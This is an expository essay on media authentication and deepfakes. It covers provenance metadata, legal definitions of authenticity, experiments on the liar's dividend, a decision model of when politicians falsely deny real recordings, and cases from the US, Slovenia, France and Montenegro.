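# Who should have the authority to declare media authentic

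## What it means to declare a recording authentic

Authenticating media means establishing that a photograph, sound recording or video is what someone says it is. Courts, archives and newsrooms did this long before computers could generate pictures. Generative AI, software that produces new images, sound or text from patterns it has learned, has made authentication much harder. People now use this software to make deepfakes, which are images, audio clips or videos that AI has created or altered and that someone presents as genuine recordings. Looking closely at the picture is a poor defence. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a research review by Jia, Yuan and colleagues from the Chinese company Tencent, reports that people can do little better than chance at telling AI-made faces from photographs of real ones, and may even rate the artificial faces as more trustworthy.

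Fakes pass as real, and a person embarrassed by a real recording can call it fake with some hope of being believed. Standards bodies, courts and legislatures disagree about who should decide whether a recording is real, partly because they use the word "authentic" in different senses.

### The mayor recording

In a hypothetical case, a 40-second phone video shows a mayor agreeing to steer a contract to a company in return for money. A city hall employee leaks it anonymously. The copy that reaches a newspaper has lost quality through compression and carries no metadata, the information a phone stores with a video, such as the time, place and device model. The video is real, but the mayor says AI generated it.

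In the opposite case, the newspaper receives the same 40 seconds of video, with the same compression and the same anonymous source, and the mayor issues the same denial, but the video is a deepfake that an enemy made to ruin him. The newspaper cannot tell from this evidence which case it is in, so any rule about whose word counts has to give a tolerable result in both. Letting the mayor's word settle the question would allow a crooked mayor to escape, while giving it no weight would leave an honest one with no defence against a forger.

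Missing metadata is common. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA, 2025) writes the main industry standard for attaching signed provenance data, a record of where a file came from and what happened to it afterwards, to media files. It acknowledges that platforms routinely remove or corrupt this data when they process an upload. Provenance data can therefore raise confidence in the files that still carry it, but it leaves all others unlabelled, as *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) points out. The missing metadata in the newspaper's copy is no evidence against the mayor and very little in his favour.

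### Authentic as what?

An item is authentic if it is what someone claims it to be, so the question "is this video authentic?" is incomplete without a claim about what the video is. Rule 901 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, *Authenticating or Identifying Evidence* (2011), similarly requires the party offering an item in court, the proponent, to support a finding that the item "is what the proponent claims it is".

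The law professor Eric Johnson argues in *What Authentication Requires* (2025) that an object is genuine only in relation to what somebody claims about it. In his example, a man named Smith uses a forged gift certificate to get a bike from a shop, and the prosecutor wants to show the certificate to the jury. Although the certificate is forged, it is authentic evidence because the prosecutor claims only that it is the piece of paper Smith handed over.

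This raises the question of who chooses the claim. Johnson discusses a California murder case, *People v. Walker*, in which police found photographs of handguns on the defendant's phone. His lawyer objected that nobody had shown the guns to be real. The appeal court replied that the prosecution had offered the photographs as pictures of guns from the defendant's phone, which they were. Johnson thinks this is the right reading of the federal rule too, though he concedes that most courts also require the proponent to prove whatever facts make the item relevant.

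Whatever its merits in court, a narrow claim of authenticity serves the public poorly. If a newspaper publishes the mayor video as "a video we received," that description could hardly be false, but readers will take it to mean much more. Whoever authenticates a recording should test the claim that people will act on.

Most such claims come down to three questions:

- Where did the recording come from?
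- Did anyone change it?
- Did what it shows actually happen?

Archivists have for years distinguished between authenticity, integrity and reliability. The Digital Preservation Coalition considers a record authentic if it is what it purports to be and came from the purported sender at the purported time. A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered, and it is reliable if people can trust its contents as a full and accurate account of the facts. A letter full of lies can therefore have authenticity and integrity without being reliable.

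Writers on deepfakes often use "authentic" to answer just one of the three questions. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), defines authentic media in its glossary as media that a camera or other capture device recorded from real-life scenes, which answers the first question. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), authenticity concerns such things as whether the content truthfully represents real events, which is the third question. So one group could call a clip authentic and the other could call it inauthentic, and both would be right by their own definitions. The UN Archives glossary describes an authentic record as one that "can be proven to be what it purports to be". The real mayor video might not meet that definition, since nobody may ever be able to prove where it came from.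 It seems better to separate the fact from the proof, because the video is an authentic phone recording of the mayor whether or not anyone can prove it.

A denial, like a claim, can address any of the three questions. "AI generated it" answers the question about origin. If the employee came forward with the phone and the original file, the mayor could turn to the second question and say that someone had cut out the moment when he refused the money. Or he could turn to the third and say that he was playing along to expose the bribe. Evidence that defeats one of these denials may not defeat the next.

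### Four hard cases

A real clip can carry a false caption, as when someone posts footage of a flood filmed years ago in another country as last night's flood in the mayor's city. The flood happened, a camera recorded it and nobody altered the file. Only the caption is false, so examining the pixels will not reveal the problem. Under Microsoft's definition, the clip is authentic media. Under the relational definition, it is authentic as footage of a flood but inauthentic as footage of last night's, which is what a viewer needs to know.

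A photograph that a phone's own software has altered is a harder case, because nobody set out to deceive. Phone cameras merge several exposures into one picture and may use AI to sharpen it, which can add detail that the lens never resolved. Under the Microsoft glossary, such a photograph is both authentic media, because a capture device took it, and synthetic media, because AI modified it. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of the two, so this case is not marginal.

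Jia and colleagues offer a more useful test, which treats an item as synthetic for a given purpose only if a generative step materially changed the property that matters for that purpose. If a phone sharpens a photo of a red car parked outside the mayor's house, the photo is still good evidence that the car was there, but it may be worthless as evidence of the number plate, since the software could have supplied the digits. The photo is authentic for the first claim but not the second, so a single "AI-altered" label would mislead people about one of them.

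Whether an accurate recording of a staged scene is authentic depends on the third question. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025), guidance for forensic examiners from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, defines staging as the physical alteration of a scene before anyone takes the picture. If two actors play out a bribe in an office, the video is authentic as a recording of two people talking but not as a recording of a bribe. The file itself may contain no evidence of staging. SWGDE tells examiners that detecting it may require help from scene investigators, a comparison with the real features of the place, or other images of it. It also warns against a common confusion about hashes, short codes that software computes from a file and that change when the file does. A matching hash shows that a copy is identical to the file it came from, but not that the scene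 was real.

The last case is a signed photograph of a screen. Some cameras now attach a cryptographic signature to each picture as they take it. If someone displays a deepfake on a good monitor and photographs it with such a camera, the signature is valid, because the camera did take the picture and nobody has changed it since. The picture is authentic as a photograph that this camera took, but false as a photograph of the event it appears to show.

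In a similar real case, the photographer Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, as Golaszewski and colleagues recount. Revocation was a fitting response because the camera had signed something it should not have. There would be no reason to revoke a certificate over the screen photograph, because that camera worked as its makers intended. C2PA acknowledges this limit. Its signed credentials let software check that the provenance data is well formed, has not been tampered with and comes from a trusted signer, but not whether the data is true.

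### Evidence, vouching and decision

The word "declare" covers several different acts, and much of the argument about authority comes from running them together.

Evidence of authenticity is anything that should change how likely a claim seems, such as the noise pattern from a camera's sensor, a second recording from across the room, or a detection program's score for a clip. Evidence varies in strength and does not commit anyone to a conclusion. Jia and colleagues observe that a detector's score can be strong enough to move a clip to the front of the review queue but far too weak to support a public accusation.

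Vouching, or attestation, is a statement by an identified party who stands behind the item. Its weight depends on what that party knows and what it would lose by being wrong. The Federal Rules of Evidence let some documents into court on this basis alone, such as papers with a notary's certificate or a public seal. The drafters accepted seals because forgery is a crime and fairly easy to detect, and they added that the other side can always dispute the document. Forensic examination also leaves room for doubt. Under the SWGDE guidance, an examiner considers two propositions, that the image is authentic and that it is not, and may conclude that manipulation is unlikely but not that it is impossible.

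Making a binding decision is a different act again. An umpire who calls a runner out is making a claim about what happened, and the claim may be wrong, but the game goes on as if it were right. J. L. Austin called such utterances "verdictive" in the classification of speech acts that Searle reviews in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. A court's finding that the mayor video is genuine would bind the parties to the case but not the voters, and it could not make a fake video real. An editor's decision likewise applies only to one newspaper, and a platform's only to what its users see.

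When a mayor tells reporters that a video is AI-generated, he is vouching for that claim, and he has a great deal to lose. The danger is that people will treat his statement as a decision about whether the video is authentic.

The six candidates for the authority to declare a recording authentic are suited to different tasks. The person in the recording often knows best what happened, but may also have the strongest reason to lie about it. The maker or publisher can say how it made or obtained the file, but also has a stake in the answer. A certification scheme, which neither made the recording nor appears in it, vouches for the file's signed history under published rules. An expert or a detector examines the recording itself and gives an opinion or a score. A court hears both sides and can bind them, but its ruling may come after the scandal is over. A government can require labels or issue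 official findings, including on recordings that embarrass its own members.

### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever judges a recording can accept a fake or reject a genuine one, and one error can become more common while the other does not. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 501 people judged speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden after being told that half were fabricated. When the speeches were shown as videos, participants wrongly doubted 15% of the real ones and wrongly believed 13% of the fakes. In a second experiment, with 302 people and fakes voiced by a text-to-speech program, participants believed 28% of those fakes and doubted 14% of the real clips of the same two men. The tools used to make the fakes are now several years old, so the percentages are a poor guide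 to today's deepfakes. The results still show that a single overall accuracy figure can hide which mistake people are making.

The two mistakes harm different people. If the newspaper accepts the fake in the mirror case, it harms the innocent mayor first, then the voters who remove him from office, and then itself when the truth emerges. If it rejects the real video, the employee has taken a risk for nothing, honest bidders lose the contract, the city goes on overpaying, and the guilty mayor benefits.

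Whether accepting a recording does less expected harm than rejecting it depends on the harm from each kind of error as well as the probability that the recording is genuine. Let *p* be that probability, *F* the harm from accepting a fake and *G* the harm from rejecting a genuine recording. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from accepting and *pG* from rejecting, so accepting is better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *G*).

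Two people with the same video and the same evidence can be right to make different decisions. Suppose the evidence puts *p*, the probability that the video is authentic, at 0.6. An editor who thinks publishing a fake would be three times as bad as holding back a real story needs *p* to be at least 0.75, so the editor should wait. A city auditor deciding whether to open an inquiry might judge missing a bribe to be four times as bad as wasting a week. The auditor needs only 0.2 and should open the inquiry now.

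The mayor's calculation is different. If the video is real, he gains when people reject it, so he wants them to reject it however strong the evidence is. If it is fake, he also wants them to reject it, and they should. Since a guilty mayor and an innocent one would issue the same denial, the denial alone should hardly change anyone's estimate of *p*. Evidence that only an innocent mayor is likely to have should change it, such as proof that he was in another city that day, or the old footage from which the forger took his face.

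## The liar's dividend in experiments

A careful listener should give a bare denial little weight, but audiences are not always careful, and knowing about deepfakes may make them too willing to believe a false one. *Deep Fakes*, by the law professors Chesney and Citron (2018), describes the damage that fabricated video could do to elections, diplomacy and journalism, and also a harm that requires no fabricated video. As people learn that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake and expect more of them to believe the denial. Chesney and Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. They wrote that it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public", so a campaign that warns people about deepfakes also helps those who lie about real recordings.

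Politicians denied true stories long before anyone could generate a video, and some of those denials worked. The liar's dividend is only the extra belief a denial gets because the audience knows about deepfakes.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the idea as a calculation. Suppose a voter believes that a share *q* of leaked political videos are fabricated. Her social media platform runs a detector that catches a share *s* of the fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the genuine videos. If the detector lets through a video that carries no signed provenance data, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the video is genuine:

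(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + *q*(1 − *s*)]

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as the probability that a video is fake even though it passed a detector. Suppose the detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos. If a voter thinks that one leaked video in ten is fabricated, the dividend is about 2%. If she thinks that half of them are, it is about 18% for the same video and detector. This doubt exists before a mayor shown in the video denies anything. Experiments on false denial mostly measure how much further people's beliefs move once he does.

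Believing a fake is the opposite error to dismissing a real recording. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults, some of whom watched a doctored clip in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. As the title indicates, the harm falls on the person in the fake. A false denial protects the person in the recording, and it does not always need to persuade anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that in a war-crimes trial it may help simply by causing delay.

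General distrust of the media is also different, because it does not necessarily favour anyone. Voters can believe either the mayor video or the mayor's story about it, whether or not they trust newspapers. *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* treats widespread distrust as a condition that makes the liar's dividend possible, and adds that a politician's supporters can raise doubts on his behalf.

### Denying a story and denying a video

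*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on whether the dividend exists. The researchers surveyed 15,287 American adults in five online studies between February 2021 and November 2022, after a pilot in August 2020. Each participant learned about a real scandal over insensitive or embarrassing remarks by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. Most participants read about the scandal, but in two of the studies some watched a clip of the remarks while others read its transcript.

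Participants then saw the politician's response, which the researchers had written. In four of the studies, the politician either said nothing or falsely blamed misinformation. The false claim came in two versions because Schiff and colleagues thought it might work in two ways. An uncertainty claim tells people that nobody can know what is true any more, which should sway those who want to be accurate but lack the means to check. A rallying claim blames the politician's opponents for the story and gives supporters a reason to stay loyal. EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, a brief from a network of political scientists, illustrates the rallying claim with a politician who says that his opponents would say anything to hurt him but that his supporters know who is on their side.

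Participants rated how much they agreed that they would support, defend, vote for and give money to the politician. Among those who read about the scandal, the uncertainty claim raised this combined score by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the rallying claim raised it by 0.21, averaged over four studies. An increase of 0.2 would move the median participant in the group whose politician stayed silent to about that group's 58th percentile. In the first study, 44% of readers said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when he blamed misinformation. Rallying claims raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's party and by 0.17 among members of the other party.

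The claims had much less effect on participants who watched the clip. Neither had a detectable effect on them in February 2021. In November 2022, the uncertainty claim again had none, but the rallying claim raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest several reasons for the change. The share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. The later study also ran just after the midterm elections, when party loyalty may have been stronger, and it recruited through a different survey company.

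Some of the gap between text and video may come from the wording of the denials. Politicians answering a written story said it was false and misleading, while those answering a video said it was a deepfake. Schiff and colleagues note that the deepfake claim may be harder to believe because it requires someone to have made the fake.

The results on belief are less consistent than those on support. Three of the studies found no significant fall in belief in the scandal, although readers became more supportive of the politician. People may therefore forgive a politician they still think guilty, perhaps because a defiant reply makes him look strong. The last study, which used text only, asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words. When he stayed silent, 44% believed that he had, compared with 36% after the uncertainty claim and 35% after the rallying claim. Neither claim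 changed trust in the media.

The remaining study, with 2,996 readers in October 2021, compared the uncertainty claim with an apology and with a flat denial that did not mention misinformation. The uncertainty claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but the flat denial by only 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. This is a problem for Chesney and Citron's claim, since the flat denial is the closest any of these studies comes to an old-fashioned lie. Schiff and colleagues accept that today's liars may gain no more than liars always did. They also suggest that flat denials may have become more effective now that everyone knows about misinformation, but their design could not test this.

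### A deepfake claim against an apology

If Schiff and colleagues are right about video, the mayor has less to gain from denying the leaked recording than from denying a newspaper's written account of it. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, considered that conclusion premature. They ran an online experiment in Germany in early 2024, using genuine clips of two American state politicians slurring their words: Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, and Robin Comey, a Democratic representative in Connecticut. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read a statement in which the politician called the video a deepfake, in the style of the uncertainty claim, and half read an apology.

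Phelan and Comey both scored higher on leadership ability after claiming a deepfake than after apologising. On a seven-point scale that averaged ratings of traits such as competence, reliability and decisiveness, Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. The difference is about one standard deviation, ten times the advantage over an apology that Schiff and colleagues found with text.

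Viewers also became more likely to think that the video was manipulated. On a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided, ratings rose from 4.09 to 5.21 for Phelan's clip and from 3.32 to 4.12 for Comey's. Viewers who read Phelan's apology were, on average, undecided about the video, even though it was genuine and Phelan had admitted to it. The researchers had defined deepfakes for everyone before asking the question, which may have caused some of that doubt.

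Doubt about the video seems to explain only part of the politicians' gain. In an exploratory analysis, Grohmann and colleagues attributed 0.20 points of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings to the belief that the video was manipulated. Trust in the media was no lower after a deepfake claim than after an apology. Participants who thought the video was manipulated tended to trust the media less, but the correlation was weak, and distrustful people may be quicker to suspect a video.

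The sample is a reason for caution. Of the 226 people who finished the experiment, the researchers excluded 44 for careless answers. The remaining 182 had volunteered through social media and a survey-sharing site, were mostly students, and had an average age of about 30. The sample is large enough to detect an effect of this size, but it does not represent an electorate well.

### When someone else calls the video fake

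In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023), the false claim came from a supposed fact-checker instead of the person on screen. Dutch adults watched a little-known genuine clip in which the European politician Frans Timmermans presented the Green Deal, the EU's climate policy programme. Some then read a fabricated fact-check saying that the climate lobby had used AI to make Timmermans say things he had never said. Others read one saying that the video contained inaccurate claims. The rest saw no fact-check at that point, although some of them saw one three days later, when everybody answered the questions again. The analysis covers the 788 people who took part both times.

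Both fact-checks made the video less credible. In a pretest with 108 people, the clip scored 4.37 out of 7 for credibility on its own and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation. In the main experiment, the loss of credibility lasted at least three days. It also depended little on whether people found the accusation convincing. Participants rated the deepfake fact-check as less credible than the one about inaccurate claims, yet the two reduced the video's credibility by similar amounts. Support for the Green Deal did not differ between the groups.

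Two groups that saw only the video on the first day still rated it significantly differently, which suggests treating the smaller differences with care. The comparison between people who had read a fact-check and the group that never saw one is more secure, since it held on both days.

On the first day, the fact-checks lowered credibility most among people who saw climate change as urgent. Hameleers and Marquart had expected them to work best on people who did not. They suggest that people who care about an issue also care more about getting it right, and so listen to a correction. If so, a false fact-check may do the most damage among people inclined to believe the recording.

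A label can also influence people when it is true. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a warning made viewers of a deepfake more likely to think it was fake and less likely to rely on it. Attacking the credibility of the supposed witness also made the video seem less reliable, but no more likely to be a deepfake. People who cannot check a video themselves may respond to a warning in much the same way whether the video is fake or real.

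### Why the video results disagree

In experiments, false deepfake claims helped American politicians little in 2021 and 2022, but greatly helped two politicians judged by Germans in 2024. The experiments differ in so many ways that no single explanation for the gap in results is secure.

The likeliest explanation is that Grohmann and colleagues compared the deepfake claim with an apology instead of silence. Without a silent group, they could not tell whether the claim helped the politicians who made it or the apology hurt those who apologised. The apology probably did hurt, because slurred speech can have innocent causes, such as illness or tiredness, and a politician who apologises for being drunk rules them out. Apologising for an offensive remark that everyone has already read concedes much less. In the American studies it seems to have been no worse than saying nothing, since the uncertainty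 claim beat silence by 0.17 standard deviations but an apology by only 0.10.

The studies' dates may also matter. Image and video generators became widely available between the last American study and the German one, so the German participants had more reason to think that a video of a politician could be fake. But the dates cannot be the whole explanation, because a deepfake accusation had already lowered the credibility of a genuine video in an experiment by Hameleers and Marquart, who submitted their paper in November 2022.

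The experiments also measured different things. Hameleers and Marquart found that belief in a video could fall while support for the policy in it stayed the same. Schiff and colleagues asked people whether they would vote for a politician or give him money, which is hard to change with one statement. Grohmann and colleagues asked people to rate how competent a stranger seemed, which is easier to change.

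Finally, the Germans were judging American politicians, for whom they could not vote. Grohmann and colleagues chose Americans so that participants would not already know the clips. Participants in the earlier experiments had found half the clips somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. The mayor's case falls between the two designs because his voters know him and have opinions about him but have never seen the video.

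These results suggest that a false deepfake claim can make people doubt a genuine video, at least for a few days, but the evidence that it saves a politician's standing with his own voters is thin. An experiment that showed voters the same new clips and varied whether the politician stayed silent, apologized or claimed the clip was a deepfake would answer much of what remains unknown. Nobody appears to have published one as of December 2026.

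### What the experiments leave out

None of the three teams varied what participants knew about deepfakes, although Chesney and Citron's claim depends on that knowledge. A direct test would teach one group about deepfakes, leave another alone, and then show both the same false denial. The effect of the rallying claim grew as the number of Americans who had never heard of deepfakes fell, but an election and a change of survey company happened over the same period.

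Nor did anyone test repeated denials. People may believe a mayor who calls one video fake, but doubt him more with each new recording he denies. Grohmann and colleagues suggest there may be a point after which further denials hurt the politician. Repetition might also help him, if each denial makes the next one sound more familiar.

There is little experimental evidence on rebuttal. In one text-only study, Schiff and colleagues followed the uncertainty claim with a fact-check that rejected it, and the politician's small gain of 0.08 standard deviations disappeared. Participants read the correction straight after the denial, which rarely happens in public life. A fact-checker's statement is also much weaker than proof. No experiment shows whether voters who had already accepted the denial would change their minds if the employee who leaked the mayor video later produced the phone and the original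 file.

Outside the laboratory, audiences sometimes rebut false claims of AI fakery themselves. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examines the case of Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician who said in July 2023 that AI had generated a leaked recording of him and two others discussing the country's 2018 revolution. Later investigations found the recording authentic. Among 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement on X, 91.4% expressed distrust of the statement and 1.9% expressed trust. Some commenters pointed out that the speakers talked over one another in a way that AI could not yet imitate, while others said they had known for years what he was like. People who reply to a politician on X are not a representative sample of the public, and they were judging him as well as the recording. The argument about overlapping voices is also weaker now, because it relied on the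 limits of AI in 2023.

All three teams also used genuine recordings, so every denial they tested was false. An honest mayor facing a forged video would need people to believe the same denial. Schiff and colleagues suspect that truthfully rejecting a deepfake may help politicians as little as falsely rejecting a real clip. To test this, researchers would have to show one audience a genuine video and another a convincing fake, give both the same denial, and compare how much it helps the politician.

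## When it pays to deny a real recording

Strategic denial means calling a recording fake because the denial is useful, whether or not the recording is real. Experiments can measure how a false denial affects an audience, but the person in the recording has to decide whether to issue one before knowing how the audience will react.

### The mayor's calculation

Suppose the leaked video is real and the mayor knows it. Let *p* now stand for the chance that a denial works and *G* for what he gains if it does. Let *q* stand for the chance that someone disproves the denial, and *L* for the loss he then suffers on top of the damage the video would have done anyway. If he cares only about himself, he will deny when

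*pG* > *qL*

A politician might value a successful denial at a gain of 100 (*G*) and a denial exposed as false at a loss of 150 (*L*), on a scale that combines votes, money and years in office. If the denial has a 0.2 chance of working and a 0.1 chance of being exposed, he expects to gain 20 and lose 15, so he denies the recording. If the chance of exposure is 0.2, the expected loss is 30 and he does better to keep quiet. The break-even chance of exposure is about 0.13.

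The chance that most people believe the denial and the chance that someone disproves it need not add up to one. In the version where the mayor is better off denying the video, there is a 70% chance that most people disbelieve him but nobody proves him wrong, which leaves him about as well off as if he had stayed silent. A denial can therefore be a sensible gamble even for someone who expects it to fail. The gamble is most attractive to people in the worst trouble. A mayor who faces prison if people believe the video has a lot to gain from doubt and not much more to lose by lying.

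A denial that judges do not believe can help the denier in ways other than delay. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* imagines a commander who says someone cloned his voice to fake an unlawful order, and a state that calls footage of mistreated detainees fabricated. It points out that such a claim may force an expensive dispute between experts, reduce the weight judges give the recording, or give the denier's allies something to say in public. Timing also matters. A mayor facing voters on Sunday needs the doubt to last only until then, and proof two months later does him less harm.

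In *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* (2024), Josh Goldstein and Andrew Lohn considered what determines how much a would-be liar expects to gain from calling true content fake. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, published the essay before that year's presidential election. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where both worked, they argue that such claims become more persuasive as AI-made audio and video become more realistic and more common. That raises *p* in the mayor's calculation.

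A liar decides whether to deny a recording using his own estimates, which may be wrong. In *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), people recorded true and false video messages about news events and wrongly expected the true ones to be more believable. Despite an incentive to lie, most told the truth when their task was to persuade, but most lied when it was not. A mayor with the same misconception would underestimate *p* and might stay silent when denial was in his interest. Conscience may also restrain him. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (2016), which combines data from 90 experimental studies, concludes that people lie surprisingly little when lying would earn them more. Neither result comes from politicians with careers at stake, so they show only that some guilty people will probably not deny.

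### What a denial tells the audience

How many guilty people deny matters to everyone who hears a denial. Let *f* now be the share of damaging recordings that are fake, and *d* the share of guilty subjects who deny, where "guilty" means only that the recording is real. Suppose that every innocent subject denies. After a denial, the chance that the recording is fake is

*f* / [*f* + (1 − *f*)*d*]

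Suppose 10 of 100 leaked recordings are fake, and the 10 innocent subjects deny them. If 30% of the 90 guilty subjects also deny theirs, 10 of the 37 denials are true, so a denied recording has a 27% chance of being fake. The denial nearly triples the audience's estimate, which was 10% before anyone spoke. If all 90 guilty subjects deny, the chance is back at 10%. If 40 of the 100 recordings are fake and every subject denies, it is 40%.

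When everyone denies, a denial carries no information. The audience's doubt then depends only on how common it thinks fakes are, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes. If fakes are rare in the mayor's city but the news is full of them, a guilty mayor benefits from as much doubt as if they were common there. The American Prospect (April 2026) described American politics as inundated with deepfakes, which suggests that both the actual share of fakes and the share people imagine are rising there.

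Under the same assumptions, if every innocent person denies a recording, anyone who says nothing must be guilty, which pushes the guilty to deny too. Zimbabwe may be close to that point. Mbofana (2026), in *Has AI now created a world of fake or unreliable evidence?*, writes that prominent people caught on leaked audio there blame AI "almost without exception". This is an opinion column with no count of cases, and some of the denials may be true. But if he is roughly right, a Zimbabwean listener learns almost nothing from a denial.

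The two formulas also affect each other, because a less credible denial is less likely to work. A crude assumption is that the chance of a denial working equals the chance the audience gives to the recording being fake. With *G* still at 100 and *L* at 150, more guilty people will then deny until denial no longer benefits them or all of them are denying.

| Share of recordings that are fake | Chance that someone disproves a false denial | Guilty subjects who deny | Chance of a fake after a denial |
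|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 63% | 15% |
| 10% | 20% | 26% | 30% |
| 40% | 10% | 100% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 100% | 40% |

When fakes are rare, doubling the chance of exposure cuts false denials by more than half and makes the remaining denials twice as credible. When fakes are common, the same increase has no effect, because audiences doubt recordings enough that every guilty person benefits from denying. Real audiences are less predictable, and supporters may back a politician they think is guilty. Still, judging by these numbers, exposure that deters liars today could stop deterring them as fakes spread.

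### Denials by politicians, parties and governments

On 2 September 2025 reporters asked President Trump about a video of someone tossing a black bag and a long white object from an upper White House window. Trump said the video had to be fake because the windows were sealed and weighed about 600 pounds each. He blamed AI, and did so again after watching the clip on a reporter's phone, Newsday (2025) reported. Hours earlier, his own staff had told several news outlets what the video showed. TIME quoted a White House official as saying it was a contractor "doing regular maintenance while the President was gone". Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, found the video's shadows and the movement of the flags consistent with a real scene.

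The official's statement is the stronger evidence, since it came from people who could check who had been in the room and had no obvious reason to invent a contractor. Farid also found no AI watermark, but that is weak evidence because many generators do not add one. Trump may have believed what he said about the windows, in which case his denial was a mistake and not a strategy. But he did describe the strategy when he said, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." Little was at stake for him in a video of a rubbish bag. The White House did not answer questions about the contradiction.

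The stakes were far higher in Slovenia, where recordings of politicians and their associates appeared online shortly before the parliamentary election of 22 March 2026. Brussels Signal's *Spy scandal and corruption claims rock Slovenian election campaign* (2026) describes how people were lured to meetings with a fictitious British investment fund and secretly recorded. An anonymous Facebook profile and a website then published clips that seemed to show corruption around the governing party, the Freedom Movement. The party and some of the people recorded said that AI had been used to manipulate all or parts of the clips, according to the *RRS Assessment Report* by Oštro, a Slovenian centre for investigative journalism. Former health minister Danijel Bešič Loredan called the recording of him inauthentic, New Eastern Europe (2026) reported.

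Oštro sent some of the clips to a specialist deepfake unit and published fact-checks based on its evaluations. According to GOV.SI's *State Secretary Vojko Volk* (2026), the police ordered a report from a foreign forensic laboratory on 18 March, four days before the vote, and received it on 18 May. The election ended almost in a tie. DW's *Slovenia election sees ruling party tied with opposition* (2026) reported that the Freedom Movement was level with its main rival, the right-wing SDS, with 99% of the votes counted. Nobody has measured whether the recordings or the denials moved any votes, but no official forensic finding could have reached voters before the election.

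The government did not settle the matter when the report came, either. At a briefing on 20 May, a journalist asked Volk, the state secretary for national security, whether the laboratory had found the recordings authentic but edited. According to the GOV.SI (2026) transcript, he declined to give details, saying he did not want to compromise the investigation. He did say there were similarities with cases abroad in which people had manipulated recordings to influence voters. The warning may have been fair, but Volk worked in the office of the prime minister whose party the recordings had damaged.

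Mladina's *Rezano, lepljeno, očiščeno* (2026) published the findings in July, after the weekly obtained the report under freedom-of-information law. Forensic scientists at Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office had examined 27 video files and found no sign of AI. They judged the files "moderately more likely" to be authentic than to be wholly or partly artificially generated. They also found that none was an original file from a recording device. Someone had processed every file, distorted some of the voices and joined several videos together.

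Those who had blamed AI were probably wrong, but the files had been edited, as others had complained. Nina Zidar Klemenčič, a lawyer in one of the clips, had said that someone spliced it so that her comments about one government's dealings seemed to be about another's. Mladina goes too far in taking the German findings as proof of such complaints, because joining videos into one file need not change what anybody seems to say. Whoever published the clips could settle the question by releasing the full recordings.

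A word like "manipulated" is useful to a denier because the denial is unlikely to be disproved when it is unclear what would disprove it. Listeners may think the speaker means that AI invented the scene, but if the scene proves real, he can say he meant the cuts in the recording.

The leakers made exposure harder too. The German scientists found no record of the time, place or device in any of the 27 files, and could not look for the noise pattern that links a video to a particular camera. Mladina attributes the missing data to professionals hiding their tracks. Facebook's processing might explain some of the missing metadata in the 18 files that came from there, but not in the nine from the website. Whatever the cause, a leaker who removes the traces of a recording's origin to protect himself also protects the person who denies it, a problem shared by the employee who leaked the mayor video.

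A government can make its claim even harder to disprove by not saying which recordings it disputes. After riots in France in October 2026, President Macron said that politicians abroad were helping to spread AI-made pictures and false accounts of the events. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), which relied on reporting by the news agency AFP, says he did not identify the images. Macron may well have been right that fakes were circulating. But nobody can test a claim about unidentified images, and people can apply it to any genuine footage they dislike.

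Declaring footage real or fake is not enough if the evidence stays private. In January 2026, a court sentenced Miloš Medenica to more than ten years in prison for organised crime. People in Montenegro later disputed whether footage showed him or an AI imitation. ETV's *When every image can be fake* reports that a police statement did not settle the question. Snežana Nikčević, of the Montenegrin organisation 35mm, said that the public had no proof that the man was Medenica and no published forensic evidence that he was AI-generated.

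### When the denial is true

False denials also harm people who never made one. If 10 of 100 recordings are fake and the person in each recording denies that it is real, a listener who disbelieves every denial is right 90 times and wrong about all 10 victims of forgery. A guilty mayor has no reason to consider that harm, so he will deny real recordings more often than is good for everyone else.

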